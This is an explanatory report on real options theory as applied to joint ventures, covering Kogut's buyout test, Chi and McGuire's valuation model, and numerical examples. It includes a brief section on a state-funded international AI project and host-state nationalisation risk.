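# Joint Ventures as Options to Buy, Expand or Leave, and What This Implies for an International AI Project

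## Joint ventures and options: the basic terms

A joint venture is a separate undertaking that two or more partners own and fund together. For example, a carmaker and a chemical company might each put $50 million into a new company that makes batteries, split its profits equally and each appoint half its board. The venture can last as long as both partners want it. It can end in a buyout, when one partner buys the other's share, or in dissolution, when the partners close the venture.

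The management scholar Bruce Kogut proposed in his 1991 article *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* that firms create joint ventures as options to expand later if the technology or the market turns out well. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, recall that people had long thought of joint ventures as marriages between organisations, with stability, long life and harmony as the signs of success. A buyout after four years looks like a failure on that older view, but on Kogut's view a short life may mean that the venture served its purpose.

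### The alternatives to a joint venture

A firm can also enter a new business without a joint venture. It can build the business alone, but then it bears the whole cost and has to learn everything a partner might already know. It can acquire a company already in the business, which gives it full control, but it commits the full price at the start, when it knows least. Li, James and colleagues (2007), in *Real Options*, point out that the seller may also misrepresent what its assets are worth. Or the firm can sign a contract, such as a licence or a supply agreement, which is usually cheaper to leave but gives it no share of the business if the business succeeds.

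A joint venture lies between a contract and an acquisition. A firm pays part of the price, learns about the business from the inside, and decides later whether to pay the rest. In the meantime, it has to share control. Timothy Folta studied this trade-off in biotechnology in 1998 and, as Li and colleagues report, found that firms tended to choose shared equity over outright acquisition when the technology was more uncertain. This is consistent with firms valuing the chance to decide later, though it doesn't show that any particular firm reasoned this way.

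### Calls, puts and the value of being able to refuse

An option is a right, but not an obligation, to take a particular action in the future at a particular cost. The standard examples come from the stock market.

A call option is the right to buy. Suppose an investor pays $6 for the right to buy a share at $50 one year from now. The $50 is the exercise price, which is what the holder of an option pays or receives when using it. If the share then trades at $70, she buys it for $50 and is $20 ahead, or $14 after the cost of the call. If it trades at $30, she doesn't use the option and has lost $6. If S is the share price at the end of the year and K is the exercise price, the call pays max(S − K, 0).

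A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If an investor owns a share and a put with an exercise price of $50, and the market price drops to $30, he can still sell the share for $50, which is $20 more than he would get without the put. If the market price rises to $70, he keeps the share and doesn't use the put. The put's payoff is max(K − S, 0), where K is the exercise price and S is the market price.

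Uncertainty makes both kinds of option more valuable. If the share in the call example will end the year at either $60 or $40, with equal odds, the call pays $10 or nothing, which is $5 on average. If the two possible prices are instead $90 and $10, the average share price is still $50, but the call pays $40 or nothing, which is $20 on average. The lower price doesn't hurt the holder, because she wouldn't use the call to buy at $40 or at $10.

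By contrast, someone who has signed a contract obliging him to buy at $50 now gains or loses $40, so the wider spread brings him nothing on average. The option's extra value comes entirely from the right to refuse. Likewise, a joint venture partner's losses are limited only if it really can refuse. A partner that has guaranteed the venture's debts, or promised to fund every later stage, has something closer to an obligation to buy.

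### From financial options to real options

The step from shares to factories came out of a puzzle about debt. Stewart Myers, a finance scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to know why firms don't borrow as much as they can when the tax system rewards borrowing. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, divided the market value of a firm into the value of the assets it already has and the present value of its opportunities to invest later:

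V = V(A) + V(G)

A firm can decline its later opportunities, so the second term behaves like a call option. If the firm must spend an amount I next year to obtain an asset, it will do so only if the asset is then worth more than I. The amount I is the exercise price. The name "real options", still used today, appears in the published version of the paper, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977). A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a later business decision such as expanding, buying, selling or closing.

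Myers's answer to the debt puzzle also shows how a real option can behave differently from a traded one. Suppose a firm can spend $50 million on an asset worth $60 million, but owes its lenders $20 million, due after the decision. If the shareholders put up the $50 million, the lenders take $20 million of the asset's value, leaving the shareholders with $40 million. So the shareholders decline, and the firm forgoes an investment that would have added $10 million of value. Nobody would let a profitable stock option lapse for this reason, but an indebted partner in a joint venture might pass up a worthwhile buyout.

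Myers considers almost every real asset to contain some option, since a firm may choose not to spend even on maintenance or advertising. Trigeorgis and Reuer use a narrower definition, which requires an actual claim on the future opportunity. That claim might come from a contract, a patent, an equity stake or knowledge that the firm has built up. A company that spreads money over many small experiments may call this an "options approach" without having acquired a right to anything. A firm also has no option if regulation, rivals or an earlier agreement will compel it to invest.

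### The parts of an option in a joint venture

Each part of a financial option has a rough counterpart in a joint venture.

| Part | Financial option | Joint venture | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying asset | A traded share | The partner's share of the venture (call) or one's own (put) | No market quotes its price |
| Exercise price | A sum in the contract | What a partner pays for the other's share, or receives for its own | The partners may settle it only when the time comes |
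| Expiry | A set date | A date in the agreement, or the moment the opportunity disappears | A rival's entry can end it without warning |
| Volatility | How widely the share price moves | How uncertain the venture's future value is | Several uncertainties act at once, and the partners can influence some of them |
| Cost of holding | The price of the option and, for a call, dividends forgone | The first contribution, later funding and managers' time | It depends on what the partners decide along the way |

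The analogy is weakest for the exercise price. The agreement may set the price from the start, but according to Li and colleagues, partners more often negotiate it later. In the battery venture, if the carmaker has the right to buy the other half for $50 million and that half becomes worth $80 million, the carmaker gains $30 million by buying. Without a set price, the chemical company can hold out for the full $80 million, and then the right to buy has value only if the half is worth more to the carmaker than to the chemical company. Trigeorgis and Reuer treat the cost of negotiating as an addition to the exercise price.

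Unlike a stock option, the option to buy out a joint venture partner also has no clear expiry date. The chance to buy while the purchase is still profitable may last ten years or disappear next month.

### The rights to acquire, to expand and to exit

A stake in a joint venture can carry several different rights, and it helps to keep them apart.

The right to acquire is a call option on the partner's share. Exercising it changes who owns the business but not its size.

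The right to expand is a call option on additional business. In *Real Options*, Trigeorgis gives the example of an oil company that can design its processing plant so that, if oil prices rise, it can later increase output by a fraction x for a further outlay I. If the basic project is worth V, the right to expand adds max(xV − I, 0). Suppose the battery venture can grow by half for $40 million. If the original plant turns out to be worth $120 million, the extension is worth $60 million and the partners gain $20 million by building it. If the plant is worth only $60 million, the extension would be worth $30 million, so they do not build it.

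Expansion and acquisition often go together, because expanding a venture requires money and usually the consent of both partners. A partner that wants to grow faster than the other may find it simplest to buy the other out. In Kogut's article, the firm exercises its option to expand by acquiring the venture.

The right to exit is a put option. Trigeorgis writes the value of a project that its owner can abandon as max(V, A), where V is the value of continuing and A is what the owner would get by abandoning it. In a joint venture, A might be a price at which the partner has agreed to buy, or a share of the proceeds from selling the equipment after the venture is dissolved. These sums can differ greatly. General-purpose equipment resells for more than equipment that suits a single product, and a partner's promise to buy is worth less if the partner may be unable to pay.

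One can't add up the separate values of these rights, because they affect one another. A partner that sells its share gives up the chance to buy its partner's share, and a firm has less reason to hesitate before joining a venture that is easy to leave.

### Waiting, or investing now to grow later

Before a firm enters any venture, it already has the option to wait. Trigeorgis gives the example of an oil investment that costs $104 million and will be worth either $180 million or $60 million in a year, with equal odds. At the 20% discount rate he assumes, the project is worth $100 million today, so investing at once loses $4 million on average. Suppose the company can wait a year and the cost stays the same. It then invests only if the project turns out to be worth $180 million, which gains it $76 million, and otherwise spends nothing. The average gain is $38 million, which is far better than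 investing now, even after heavy discounting for the delay.

The result depends on the investment being hard to undo. If the company could sell the project for what it paid, it would have no reason to wait, since a mistake would cost nothing. Firms should therefore hold back when uncertainty is high and money is hard to recover, and there is evidence that they do. Li and colleagues cite a study of Italian manufacturers in which Guiso and Parigi estimated that a rise in uncertainty from the sample average to the 95th percentile cuts planned investment by 15.3%, with the level of demand unchanged.

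But a firm that waits may also lose out, because an early investment may be the only way to get a later and larger one. A firm that never built the first plant may lack the knowledge, the customers or the claim on its partner that would let it build the second. Such an early investment gives the firm a growth option, which also becomes more valuable as uncertainty rises. Uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for waiting and the case for investing early, so knowing that a market is uncertain doesn't tell you whether to enter it. Much depends on whether an early entrant can shut rivals out. Folta and O'Brien, whose work Li and colleagues also review, found that uncertainty mostly discourages firms from entering an industry but encourages entry where the potential for strategic growth is high.

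A joint venture appeals to a firm because a modest stake secures a place in the later, larger investment while letting the firm put off most of the commitment. It is a compromise, though, because the partner also has a place in that investment.

The kind of uncertainty matters as much as the amount. Exogenous uncertainty, such as how large market demand will be, resolves over time whatever the partners do. Endogenous uncertainty, such as whether the partners can work together, is the kind they resolve by acting.

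The economist Robert Pindyck's analysis of large construction projects, such as nuclear power plants, illustrates the difference. The future price of steel will become known whether or not anyone builds, so a builder who is unsure about it has a reason to wait. But a builder learns nothing by waiting about how difficult the plant is to build, because that becomes known only through building it. Demand can be a mixed case. It is the textbook example of exogenous uncertainty, but, as Trigeorgis and Reuer note, a firm that sells a product on a small scale in a new country learns about demand there by acting. A joint venture usually faces both kinds of uncertainty, and *Collaborative Ventures and Value of Learning* (Chi and McGuire, 1996) uses a simple model to show that uncertainty about the market and uncertainty about the partner can each add to the venture's value.

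### When the partners are states

In this report, an international AI project is a proposed undertaking in which several states jointly fund and govern the development of advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches one in which the United States would hold 52% of the equity and host half the data centres. A government nationalizes an asset when it takes ownership or control of it, with or without compensation. International law permits this under conditions that an OECD paper lists as a public purpose, a basis in law, no discrimination, and compensation. The host state, where a venture's physical assets are located, therefore has a power over them that an ordinary business partner lacks, even if the joint venture agreement does not grant it. Forethought proposes giving all the founding members kill switches in case the United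 States takes full control of the data centres once the project has succeeded. It calls such a move defection. Treating it as the exercise of an option, which a state might even have had in mind when it joined, is an inference from the theory of joint ventures.

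## Kogut's argument that a joint venture is an option to buy, and his 1991 test

Kogut's argument applies to firms that want a place in a market before they can tell how large it will become. He doesn't claim that this is the motive for every joint venture. In *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, an article for managers in Chief Executive, he lists fear, profit and learning as the most common motives.

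He uses "fear" to mean a firm's worry that a supplier or customer it depends on will exploit it. A supplier might quote a low price, wait until the buyer has designed its product around the part, and then claim unexpected costs. If both firms have money in a joint venture, each has something to lose by cheating. Profit can come from lower costs and new products, but also from weaker competition in an industry with few firms.

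Kogut (1988), in *Joint ventures*, had developed the learning motive into a theory of its own, proposing that firms use joint ventures to acquire knowledge from one another. A licence can transfer a patent or a design, but it is poorly suited to transferring what an organisation knows how to do. His magazine article gives the example of Honeywell and Ericsson, which developed an office telephone switch together for the American market. Ericsson had the switching technology, and Honeywell knew which software features American users wanted.

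A firm could join a venture for any of these reasons and still have no plan for ending it. The option argument explains when a venture should end and why one partner should then own all of it.

### From a shared foothold to a buyout

Two firms first split the cost of entering an uncertain market. In the battery venture described earlier, the carmaker and the chemical company each risk $50 million instead of $100 million. While the venture runs, the carmaker learns how to manufacture battery cells and the chemical company learns what carmakers need from the cells, which neither could easily have learned from outside. After a few years, at least one of them may be able to run the business alone.

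Now suppose demand for batteries grows much faster than expected. The plant is too small, and a larger one needs new capital that neither partner has promised. The partners must therefore renegotiate who will pay for the expansion and how much of the larger business each will own, and they probably disagree about what that business is worth. The carmaker may value it more, because it can put the batteries into its own cars while the chemical company can only sell them. If so, the carmaker can buy the chemical company's half, and the chemical company leaves with a capital gain.

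In Chief Executive, Kogut calls this the ideal course for a promising venture. He regards a dissolution as a business failure or a sign of conflict between the partners, whereas an acquisition mainly suggests that the buyer values the venture more than the seller does.

None of this requires a contract clause giving the carmaker a right to buy. *Real Options in Sequential Stock Acquisitions* (Iriyama, 2009) quotes Kogut's warning not to confuse such a clause with the real option. For Kogut, the option is "the economic opportunities to expand and grow", which a partner has access to because it is already in the venture.

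This lets the theory apply to ventures whose contracts never mention a buyout, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Researchers can't tell from contracts which firms hold the option, and managers may not think of their stake as an option. Kogut therefore looked at the timing of buyouts. If partners treat their stakes as options to expand, they should buy when they get good news about the market.

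### When a partner should buy

Kogut's decision rule applies Myers's division of value, into existing assets (A) and later opportunities (G), to the whole venture as each partner sees it. The opportunities depend on a market variable m, such as the demand for batteries:

V = A + G(m)

A partner buys when the other's share is worth more to it than the price.

Suppose the battery plant, as it now operates, is worth $80 million to either partner. If demand develops as expected, the chance to expand adds $20 million. The whole venture is then worth $100 million to either partner, and a half share is worth $50 million, so neither gains by buying out the other.

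If demand jumps, the growth opportunities might become worth $120 million to the carmaker but only $60 million to the chemical company. Half the venture would then be worth $100 million to the carmaker and $70 million to the chemical company, so selling that half to the carmaker at any price in between would leave both better off. At $85 million, the carmaker would pay $15 million less than the half is worth to it, and the chemical company would make $35 million on the $50 million it put in.

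With no price set in advance, one partner will buy out the other only if they value the stake differently, so good news about the market is not enough to produce a sale. Kogut's test concerns only the market signal. Iriyama objects that Kogut never says which partner will buy, although good news should make both want to. For instance, when Wal-Mart bought the remaining 33.5% of its joint venture with the Mexican retailer Cifra in 1997, Cifra tried to capture some of the increase in value.

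A partner should also consider whether to buy now or later, because once it has bought, it can no longer wait for more information. Iriyama writes the condition for buying as

S − C(S, σ) > P

Here S is the value of what the partner would acquire, P is the exercise price, and C is the value of continuing to hold the option, which depends on S and the uncertainty σ. With S at $100 million and P at $85 million, the carmaker should buy now only if keeping the option open is worth less than $15 million. As the market's future becomes clearer, the carmaker has less to learn by waiting, so C falls and buying immediately becomes more attractive.

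### Why good news should lead to a quick purchase and bad news to no action

Someone who holds a call option on a share that pays no dividend usually does best to wait until the option expires, because she loses nothing by waiting and can still decide not to buy. If joint venture partners behaved the same way, buyouts would come long after the news that made them worthwhile, and a researcher would have trouble connecting the two.

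But a partner in a growing market loses money by waiting. Customers whom a larger battery plant would have served buy from someone else, and rivals build their own plants. These lost profits resemble the dividends that the holder of a call option misses by not yet owning the share. The price of the other partner's half may also rise, since that partner sees the same growth. Partners should therefore tend to buy soon after good news arrives. *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* hypothesizes that a signal from the product market that the venture has become more valuable should trigger the acquisition.

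Bad news makes the option to buy less valuable, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to use it or to close the venture. Suppose demand for batteries falls, the growth opportunities become worthless for now, and the plant is worth only $60 million in operation. If the partners could sell the equipment for $30 million, they would lose $30 million by closing, along with the chance to expand if demand recovered. The money they spent building the plant is gone in either case, so it shouldn't affect the decision.

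This reasoning assumes that the venture is cheap to keep. If the battery plant needed $10 million of new money every year to stay open, the same fall in demand might well justify closing it. The theory predicts that partners will wait through bad news only when the chance of a recovery is worth more than the cost of waiting.

### Joint ventures as gradual sales

Kogut also recognised that some buyouts have little to do with growth. In a mature industry with only a few large firms, a firm may no longer want to compete alone but not be ready to sell its business outright. A joint venture with a competitor lets it leave in stages.

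His example in Chief Executive is the power-generation venture between Westinghouse and the engineering group Asea Brown Boveri (ABB). The contract gave ABB a call and Westinghouse a put. Kogut thought Westinghouse would probably sell, and that it was staying either because it couldn't yet commit to leaving or because ABB couldn't yet run the American operations alone. He also argued that a buyout would suit the rest of the industry better than closing the venture, because the separated partners might both invest in new plants in a market that was already mature.

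Kogut suspected that Honeywell in computers, Firestone in tyres and Dresser in trucks had made similar arrangements. Critics at the time complained that Japanese partners were robbing American firms of their technology. Kogut suggested that some of these American firms were no longer willing to carry on alone. If so, one should compare what they earned from the venture with what they would have earned by selling the business at once, not with what they might have earned as successful independent producers.

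A buyout can therefore be the start of an expansion or the last stage of a sale, and we can't tell which is more common by counting buyouts. The two differ in timing, because a partner buying to expand should act when the market grows unexpectedly, while a partner completing a planned purchase in a mature industry has no particular need to wait for growth.

### The sample and the market signals

Kogut studied 92 manufacturing joint ventures in the United States. He used shipments of the relevant products to measure the news that partners received about their markets.

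An industry's annual growth is the simplest signal, but it doesn't separate unexpected growth from growth that everyone expected. If shipments have grown by 8% a year for a decade, the partners have presumably planned for another 8%, but growth of 15% would be a surprise. The departure from the long-run trend matters because, as Iriyama explains the argument, managers compare market signals with their baseline forecasts and value the venture more highly when the signals rise above that baseline.

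Kogut used total industry shipments, which a single venture can rarely do much to change, so the uncertainty they capture is almost entirely outside the partners' control. If he had used the venture's own sales, a link between sales and buyouts would have been hard to interpret, because a partner that already intended to buy might have worked harder to raise sales, or might have held them down to get a lower price.

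The drawback of industry data is that a particular venture can perform very differently from its industry. A battery plant can fail in a booming market because its product is poor. Random mismatches of this kind generally make a real relationship look weaker than it is, so they are more likely to hide an effect than to create a false one.

### How a hazard model works

Some ventures in any sample are still running when the study stops, so a researcher can't measure how long ventures last just by comparing their ages when they ended. Leaving out the surviving ventures makes lifespans seem shorter than they are, and treating their current age as their final age causes a similar error.

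A hazard model avoids this by treating each year separately. The hazard rate for a year is the share of ventures that ended that year, out of all those that could have. In Chief Executive, Kogut explains how to count the ventures at risk in the third year. He starts with all 92, then subtracts those that ended in the first two years and those that are still running but haven't yet reached three years.

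Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 12 ventures ended in their first two years and another 10 have not yet reached their third. That leaves 70 at risk of ending in the third year. If seven of them do, the hazard rate for that year is 7/70, or 10%. The young ventures still count toward the rates for the years in which researchers observed them.

The next step is to see what raises or lowers the hazard. Kogut compares this with medical research on how smoking changes the likelihood of cancer. A common form of the model is

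h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The first term, h₀(t), is the baseline hazard for a venture of age t. Each x is a characteristic of the venture or its industry, and each b measures how strongly that characteristic affects the hazard. A positive b means a higher x makes an ending more likely. If unexpected growth multiplies the hazard of a buyout by 1.5, it raises a venture's chance of a buyout this year from 10% to about 15%.

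The market signal can take a new value each year, so the researcher can use the model to link a buyout to the news just before it. The researcher can also include other characteristics to compare ventures that are alike in those respects. Industry concentration is especially important to include because Kogut describes gradual sales in industries with few competitors.

Kogut's test depends on his distinction between acquisitions and dissolutions. The usual method is to estimate a separate hazard for each kind of ending. In the analysis of acquisitions, a venture that closes in its fourth year counts as at risk of acquisition until then and drops out afterwards. If Kogut had combined the two kinds, more buyouts in good years might have offset fewer closures, and growth would have appeared to have no effect.

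### What Kogut found

*Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* reports that unexpected growth in the product market made acquisition more likely, but unexpected shortfalls in shipments did not affect the likelihood of dissolution. Kogut concluded that this asymmetry strongly supports the view of joint ventures as options to expand.

Kogut's magazine article describes other influences on whether a venture ended in acquisition or dissolution. Acquisitions were also more likely in industries with few competitors, as one would expect if some ventures were gradual sales. Dissolutions depended largely on whether the partners had other business agreements with each other. Partners with such agreements had more to lose from a break, and their ventures were more stable.

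Kogut found that one owner was more likely to take over the venture when its market boomed. This is the stronger half of his evidence, because the option theory predicts it and it isn't obvious without the theory. The older view of joint ventures as marriages implies that a boom should help keep partners together, since they have more profit to share and less to quarrel about.

The asymmetry is also evidence against two other explanations of the buyouts. One is an industry shakeout, in which weaker firms leave and stronger ones buy what remains. A shakeout usually comes when an industry has too much capacity, so it should produce buyouts and closures when shipments disappoint. It doesn't readily explain buyouts that follow unexpected growth.

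The other explanation is that managers are short-sighted and assume that this year's market will last. Such managers would buy in good years, as Kogut found, but they should also close ventures in bad years, and he found no sign of that. This rebuttal is weaker than the one to the shakeout explanation because it relies on the absence of an effect. It also assumes that managers overreact equally to good and bad news. Managers who are too optimistic in booms and reluctant to admit failure in slumps would produce the same asymmetry without considering option value.

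### How much the missing effect on dissolutions can prove

When a study of 92 ventures finds no effect, there may be none, but there is also a serious possibility that the sample was too small to reveal one. The precision of a hazard model depends mainly on how many endings of each kind the researcher observes, and only some of these ventures ended in acquisitions, while others may not have ended at all.

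Suppose 25 of the ventures had dissolved and the estimated effect of a shortfall was exactly zero. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a one-standard-deviation shortfall would run from a fall of about a third in the dissolution hazard to a rise of almost a half. Even if all 92 ventures had dissolved, the data could not have ruled out a rise of about 23%. So the result is compatible with shortfalls having no effect, but also with an effect large enough for the partners to notice.

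Another problem is that Kogut's conclusion depends on a difference between two effects. One estimate can be statistically significant while another is not, even though the two are close together. Establishing an asymmetry means showing that good news affects buyouts more than bad news affects dissolutions, and this takes more data than showing that only one effect differs clearly from zero.

The effect may also be missing for a reason unrelated to options. If partners close ventures mainly because they fall out, dissolutions won't follow the market closely, whatever the partners think about future growth. Kogut's own work points in this direction. *The Stability of Joint Ventures* (Kogut, 1989) examined how long-term relationships between partners steady a venture and how rivalry between them can undermine it. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, a later study of electronics ventures,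 found that a venture was significantly less likely to survive if its partners competed outside it.

This evidence supports Kogut's decision to study buyouts and dissolutions separately, but it makes the asymmetry less distinctive of option theory. An option theorist expects partners to keep a venture open through a slump because it may recover. Someone who thinks that conflict causes most dissolutions also expects slumps to matter little, so Kogut's result doesn't help distinguish the two explanations on this point.

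### Sales in bad years, and the motive for joining

Iriyama raises a different objection, that Kogut considers only the option to buy. A partner may also hold a put, or option to sell, which it would want to use when the market does worse than expected. In 2005, DaimlerChrysler bought the rest of a Japanese truck-making venture from Mitsubishi Motors while the truck industry was stagnating in Japan and elsewhere in Asia. On Iriyama's account, the seller in such conditions is exercising a put, and the buyer is merely agreeing to the deal.

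When one partner sells its share to the other in a bad year, the venture ends in an acquisition, so looking for the effects of bad news only among dissolutions misses these sales. Kogut's finding that buyouts became more likely after unexpected growth suggests that purchases in good times outweighed sales made in bad times out of necessity or disappointment, but it doesn't show that the partners had no option to sell.

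Some acquisitions may not involve a partner's option to buy. In Chief Executive, Kogut notes that an outsider may value the venture more highly than the partners do. A booming market attracts such buyers. It also gives the partners more cash and makes borrowing easier for them, which could lead to more acquisitions of every kind. Comparing buyouts with dissolutions doesn't rule this out. To do that, one would want to know whether unexpected growth raises the rate of joint venture buyouts more than the rate of ordinary takeovers in the same industry.

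Finally, Kogut's test is about how ventures end, but his larger claim is that firms create them as options. A firm might enter a venture out of fear of its supplier, without planning to buy it, and still make an offer when the market takes off. In the data, it would look the same as a firm that had planned for that possibility from the start. To find out what firms intended, a researcher would need evidence from when they joined, such as the size of the stake they chose, the rights they negotiated or what their managers wrote about the decision.

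## What the option is worth, and to which partner

The carmaker clearly benefits from a right to buy out the chemical company on good terms. But the chemical company has to agree to the venture too, and its gain from granting that right is less obvious. Chi and McGuire address this question with a two-stage model of a venture between a multinational and a local firm. In the first stage, the firms invest without knowing how the venture will turn out. In the second, they find out, and one may buy the other's share.

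### What the holder gains

Suppose at first that the multinational holds both a call and a put, at prices fixed in the contract. Let I be the total investment, s the multinational's share and x what the whole venture turns out to be worth. In the second stage, the multinational takes the largest of three amounts:

- If it buys, it gets x − (1 − s)aI.
- If it stays, it gets sx.
- If it sells, it gets sbI.

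The factors a and b set the two exercise prices as multiples of the original investment. If a = 1, the multinational can buy its partner's share for what the partner put in. If b = 1, it can sell its own share for what it put in.

This example applies the formula to invented numbers, with the carmaker from the battery venture as the holder. The plant costs $100 million and each partner pays half, so I = 100 and s = 0.5. The example also assumes a = b = 1. A year later the venture is worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal odds, and both partners discount next year's money at 10%. The carmaker's choices, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

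| Outcome | Buy | Stay | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture worth 150 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Venture worth 50 | 0 | 25 | 50 |

The carmaker buys after the good outcome and sells after the bad one, which gives it $75 million on average. That is worth $68.2 million today, or $18.2 million more than the $50 million it put in. Without the options, it would have to stay in both cases and would get $50 million on average. That is worth $45.5 million today, so it would lose $4.5 million. The two options are therefore worth $22.7 million to the carmaker, enough to make the venture worth joining.

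A narrower spread of outcomes makes the venture's options less valuable, as it does with options on shares. If the venture could only turn out to be worth $120 million or $80 million, the options would be worth $9.1 million, and if it were certain to be worth $100 million, they would be worth nothing.

### What the other partner loses

The chemical company has to take the other side of both transactions, selling a half worth $75 million for $50 million after the good outcome and paying $50 million for a half worth $25 million after the bad one. Its average payoff falls from $50 million to $25 million, and its net value today falls from −$4.5 million to −$27.3 million. Its loss of $22.7 million equals the carmaker's gain.

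So the chemical company should demand at least $22.7 million for granting the options, and the carmaker should pay no more than that. If they agree on this sum, both are back at a loss of $4.5 million and neither has a reason to join. The contract doesn't have to state a price for the options, since the carmaker can make a concession elsewhere in the negotiations instead. But the chemical company can demand compensation only if it is free to refuse, and it couldn't refuse a government able to seize the plant without its consent.

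Leaving the price open doesn't help either, because partners who value the venture equally then have nothing to gain from a sale.

A one-sided option can even reduce the partners' combined wealth. Chi and McGuire intend *a* to include more than the contract price. Buying may cut the buyer off from skills it hasn't yet learned from its partner, which makes buying more expensive. It may also stop the buyer's own secrets from leaking, which makes buying cheaper. Suppose the carmaker would have to spend $10 million replacing the chemical company's engineers, so that *a* = 1.2. After the good outcome it would still buy, because it would end up with $90 million instead of $75 million. But the chemical company would receive only $50 million, so the two would have $140 million between them instead of $150 million. Both would do better if the chemical company paid the carmaker $20 million not to use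 its call.

These results depend on the assumption that the partners differ only in which one holds the options. If one partner dislikes risk more than the other, it may be willing to pay more for protection than the other would need to be paid to provide it. Both can then gain, even though they agree on what the venture is worth.

### When the partners may value the venture differently

The option is valuable to the partners jointly when they may end up with different uses for the venture. The carmaker might find that the batteries suit its next model, while the chemical company has no other customers for them. Or the chemical company might find that the cell chemistry is useful in products the carmaker doesn't make.

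Chi and McGuire represent this by letting each partner's later valuation be high or low with equal odds, independently of the other's. In the battery example, each partner will value the whole venture at either $150 million or $50 million. If their valuations differ, the partner with the higher one buys the other's half for $50 million, which is half of the $100 million midpoint. The four cases below are equally likely, with payoffs again in millions of dollars.

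| Value to the carmaker | Value to the chemical company | What happens | Carmaker's payoff | Chemical company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | Both stay | 75 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | Both stay | 25 | 25 |
| 150 | 50 | Carmaker buys | 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 150 | Chemical company buys | 50 | 100 |

Each partner now gets $62.5 million on average, compared with $50 million if neither could buy the other out. After discounting, each expects to gain $6.8 million from the venture, rather than lose $4.5 million without the option. This time, neither partner gains at the other's expense, because the half the carmaker buys is worth $75 million to it and only $25 million to the chemical company.

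Chi and McGuire conclude that the option to buy or sell creates value for the partners together if, and only if, they think they might later value the venture differently. They add that partners who foresee this possibility may form the venture partly because of it. Kogut had already observed that a difference in valuation is the likely reason for a buyout.

The joint gain therefore comes from uncertainty that may affect the partners differently. In the example, the gain before discounting is 25 × (1 − ρ) million dollars, where ρ is the correlation between the two partners' valuations. It is $25 million when the valuations are independent, $12.5 million when their correlation is 0.5, and zero when they always move together.

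Chi and McGuire give the example of Taligent, which IBM and Apple set up to develop an operating system for their next personal computers, with Hewlett-Packard joining later. Taligent's output fitted IBM's technology better than its partners', and IBM eventually absorbed the venture. This is consistent with the model, because the asset ended up with the firm that had the most use for it. But this single case doesn't show whether the partners had that possibility in mind when they founded Taligent.

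### Why a contract might name one partner as the holder

In the example with independent valuations, the partners start in identical positions. Each is as likely to buy as to sell, so they have no reason to give the option to one of them in particular. Chi and McGuire therefore distinguish differences that may appear later, which make a transfer worthwhile, from differences the partners can already see when they sign, which give them a reason to trade the option itself.

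For instance, the chemical company may be fairly sure that it will never value the plant more than the carmaker does. A right to buy is then worth little to the chemical company, which can trade that right to the carmaker for a better share of the profits. The partners may also differ in how fast they can learn from each other, or in how uncertain they are about what the venture will be worth to them.

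### How large a stake the holder wants

The original investment also affects what an option is worth. The table uses the earlier case in which the partners agree on the venture's value, except that the carmaker now holds only a call or only a put. It gives the carmaker's net value today, in millions of dollars, before subtracting anything the carmaker pays for the option.

| Carmaker's initial share | With only a call | With only a put |
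|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 90% | −5.9 | 12.3 |

With a call and a 10% share, the carmaker risks only $10 million at the start. If the venture succeeds, the carmaker buys the other 90% for $90 million and owns a business worth $150 million. If the venture fails, the carmaker is left with a tenth of a bad business. A larger initial share would increase its loss in a failure but not its final share in a success, since the call already lets it buy the whole venture.

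A put has the opposite effect because it covers the holder's own share. A 90% stake is worth $135 million to the carmaker if the venture succeeds, and the carmaker gets its $90 million back if it fails. The chemical company bears the loss, so the carmaker wants as large a stake as it can get.

Both preferences depend on the terms. The carmaker prefers a small stake with a call because it can buy the rest later at today's price. If the call price were instead based on a value of $150 million for the whole venture, the call would be worthless here and the carmaker would have no reason to start small. The put justifies buying more shares only if the venture's possible values are far enough apart. If the venture could only be worth $105 million or $95 million, a holder that could sell at cost would get $102.50 on average for every $100 invested. At a discount rate of 10%, it would lose money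 on every extra share.

Chi and McGuire predict that a partner with a call at a fixed price will tend to bargain for a smaller share of the venture than it would without one, and give something up in exchange. They don't claim that the call alone determines how ownership is divided, because ownership also gives each partner a reason to contribute work that the other can't easily monitor. If the carmaker owned only 10% of the plant, it would have little reason to send its best engineers there.

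### Know-how that leaks to the partner

A partner may learn things in a joint venture that it can later use on its own. Chi and McGuire divide this risk into two parts, depending on whether the multinational can still do anything about it.

The first part is c, the expected cost of what the partner learns before the multinational can react. For example, once the chemical company has seen the carmaker's battery software, it keeps that knowledge even if the venture ends. The multinational should therefore subtract c from the venture's value at the start. A joint venture creates options to buy and sell, but a firm that enters one gives up the option to keep all its knowledge private.

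The second part is y, the extra benefit or cost of ending the venture after the partners have learned more about each other. It is positive if ending the venture protects secrets the partner hasn't yet seen, and negative if it cuts the multinational off from skills it still needs. The multinational gets y if it buys or sells, but not if it stays.

In the example where the carmaker holds both options at a fixed price, suppose y is equally likely to be +$40 million or −$40 million. If the chemical company proves untrustworthy, the carmaker ends the venture, buying after a good outcome and selling after a bad one. If the chemical company proves honest and useful, the carmaker keeps it as a partner in both cases. The carmaker's average payoff rises from $75 million to $82.5 million, even though y is zero on average, and its net value today rises from $18.2 million to $25 million, minus c. If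 y could only be +$20 million or −$20 million, the carmaker would make the same choices as it would without uncertainty about y, so the uncertainty would be worth nothing to it.

The gain depends on revealing know-how gradually. The carmaker can first share know-how it could bear to lose, see how the chemical company behaves, and then decide whether to share the rest. Chi and McGuire suggest this is much of what managers mean by building trust. If the most valuable knowledge has to be shared on the first day, nearly all the risk falls under c. In the example, an expected loss of $30 million from early leaks would make the venture a bad investment even with both options.

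### Buying something whose quality is hidden

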